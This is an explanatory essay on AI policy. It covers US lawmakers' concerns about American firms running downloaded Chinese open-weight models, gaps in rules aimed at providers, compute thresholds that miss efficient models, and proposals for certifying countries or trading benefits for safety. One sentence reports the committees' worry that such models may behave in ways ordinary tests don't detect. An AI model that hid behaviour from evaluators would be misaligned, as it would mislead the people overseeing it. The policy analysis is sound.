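American companies already rely on models whose developers the US government can't easily control. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly examined three companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of its Qwen models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers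 and had paid them nothing.

The American government therefore has no sale to block, and the Chinese developer has no account to close. According to the committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could prevent Airbnb from getting the next Qwen model, but Airbnb would still have its current copy.

The committees compare these models with telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after Congress first heard warnings about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. A model is harder to trace than telephone equipment because a company can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without revealing its origin.

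An embedded model should usually be easier to replace than Huawei's equipment, however. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months, which is slow but much faster than the removal of Huawei's equipment. The committees also acknowledge that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Their main remaining worry is that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

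EU law has a similar difficulty with downloaded models. The Act gives duties to importers and distributors of AI systems, but Freshfields notes that these roles don't exist for general-purpose models. A regulator therefore can't hold a European website responsible as an importer for passing on a Chinese model's parameters. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the provider's duties. A start-up in Berlin would then need a copyright policy for a model it didn't train, and might have no way to find out what the training data contained.

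### A hypothetical country moves to local models

A hypothetical country gets all its AI from foreign companies' servers and requires providers to block certain dangerous requests. The large providers, which account for 90% of use, comply. Then some organisations start running downloaded models on their own machines.

If a share s of all use moves to local models, and a separate rule binds a share q of that local use, the two rules together cover

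0.9 × (1 − s) + q × s.

| Share of use on local models | Covered by the rule on providers alone | Covered if a rule on users also binds half of local use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 72% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 18% | 58% |

A country can lose half its coverage without any provider breaking the rule. Nothing in the first column requires bad intentions either, since hospitals might choose local models to save money or keep patient records private.

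The percentages are also a poor guide to how much danger remains. Suppose 1% of use is dangerous, and the people responsible switch to local models first to avoid the block. The rule would still cover 89% of use but none of the dangerous part. If instead hospitals and tax offices switch while most criminals keep using ordinary chatbots, coverage would fall sharply with much less effect on safety.

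A country can recover some of the lost coverage by regulating the organisations that use AI, which lawyers call *deployers*. A government can't order Alibaba to change Airbnb's copy of Qwen, but it can order Airbnb to test the model, keep records or stop using it. The committees' recommendations are mostly rules of this kind. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product.

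Such rules suit employers, hospitals and banks, which regulators can find and penalise. They are almost useless against an anonymous attacker, because breaking a rule on AI adds little to the risk the attacker already takes by breaking into a network. Enforcing them also takes many more inspectors than enforcing a rule on five providers. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in the area covering data, supply chains and open-source AI. In the hypothetical country, covering half of local use would be an achievement.

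### Rules that count training compute miss efficient models

Lawmakers often use the number of operations in a model's training to decide which models need special safety measures. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and more computation has usually meant a more capable model. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10^25 operations, the EU presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26.

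On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that level had advanced the capability frontier, so a threshold of 10^26 can miss some of the best models in the world.

The largest models may still be above it. In a forum discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" would be true even if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, had used more. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model.

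Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects this threshold to affect the company more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The recommendation is more credible because companies rarely volunteer for a rule that would cover more of their own products.

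A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 delays this by only about 15 months.

Developers who are slightly behind are especially likely to fall below a fixed threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5, probably used about twice as many operations, which would also put it below the threshold. A rule meant for the most capable models could cover the American leader but miss a freely downloadable Chinese model that catches up six months later. The EU can avoid this by using its power to designate a model on other grounds,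 such as its capabilities.

The backslashN post also raises a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. At 40% of top speed for three months, training with 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H200 chips, and training with 10^25 takes about 3,200. Inspectors would find the smaller group much harder to spot. Controls on the chips themselves remain useful, though. The November 2026 US rule on remote computing applies from roughly 760 H200s, which would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

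Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use *pretraining loss* in deciding when developers should slow down. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so it would reflect what a more efficient model had learned. But it does not cover the later stage, in which developers teach models to write code or solve scientific problems, so Kaplan thinks a limit based on it would need other safeguards.

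No measurement made during training can show everything a model will be able to do. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe gains that come after training, such as those from better tools or more time to think. In one example, combining several attempts at a problem let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. They recommend adding rules for the companies, the finished systems and the cloud services that run those systems. A rule on companies would work well for Anthropic, which is one legal entity in a known place, but would do less about a stranger who improves a downloaded model.

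### Could countries certify one another?

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose enforcing common standards through trade. An international body would certify whole countries that have adequate AI rules and enforce them. Each country would remain responsible for its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

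Aviation has a similar system. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that India's aviation authority fell short of international standards. Indian airlines could keep their flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, however safe an individual airline was. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

Trager and colleagues also use the Financial Action Task Force as a model. It publishes lists of countries with weak rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, which makes banks more cautious about doing business there. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than unlisted countries. This is good evidence that pressure on a whole country can change its laws, but weaker evidence that it changes what banks and criminals do.

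AI would be harder to certify than aviation. An inspector can count aircraft and read maintenance logs, but the House report suggests that even a domestic company's customers may not know which model a product uses. A ban on imports that rely on uncertified AI would need a reliable list of models for almost everything a country sells. The chip controls look more practical, because a few companies make the chips and governments already license their export.

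The United States and China would also have to accept that the certifying body could refuse them. Nobody could easily deny American chips to the United States, so the threat of losing chips would mainly affect countries that are already behind. A country with honest officials but few AI specialists might fail its inspection, lose access to chips and fall further behind. Certification would therefore need money and training for inspectors, as well as enough time for poor countries to prepare.

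### Sharing benefits in return for safety

A leading country can instead offer benefits to governments that accept safety rules. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they could share in peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

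For AI, the benefits might include chips, cheap access to the best models, a share of the profits or help training doctors and engineers. In return, a country could agree to inspect large data centres, report accidents and require its hospitals and banks to test the models they use. Such an agreement would directly address local use, which rules on foreign providers can't cover.

Whether the leading country can enforce the bargain depends partly on what it offers. It can easily withdraw access to a model on its own servers, but not downloaded parameters or delivered chips. Partners want benefits that are hard to withdraw. After the June directive, a government might reasonably refuse permanent duties in exchange for access that Washington could end in an evening.

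The offer is also worth less when the building lag is short. If a free Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, access to the American model gives a country's clinics a six-month advantage at most, and many wouldn't notice the difference. They would benefit more from electricity, computing power and trained staff, which downloading a model doesn't provide. Early access is still valuable to cyber defenders, as ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 showed. A government could offer that access to the national agencies that protect hospitals and banks, in return for prompt reports of the flaws and attacks they find.
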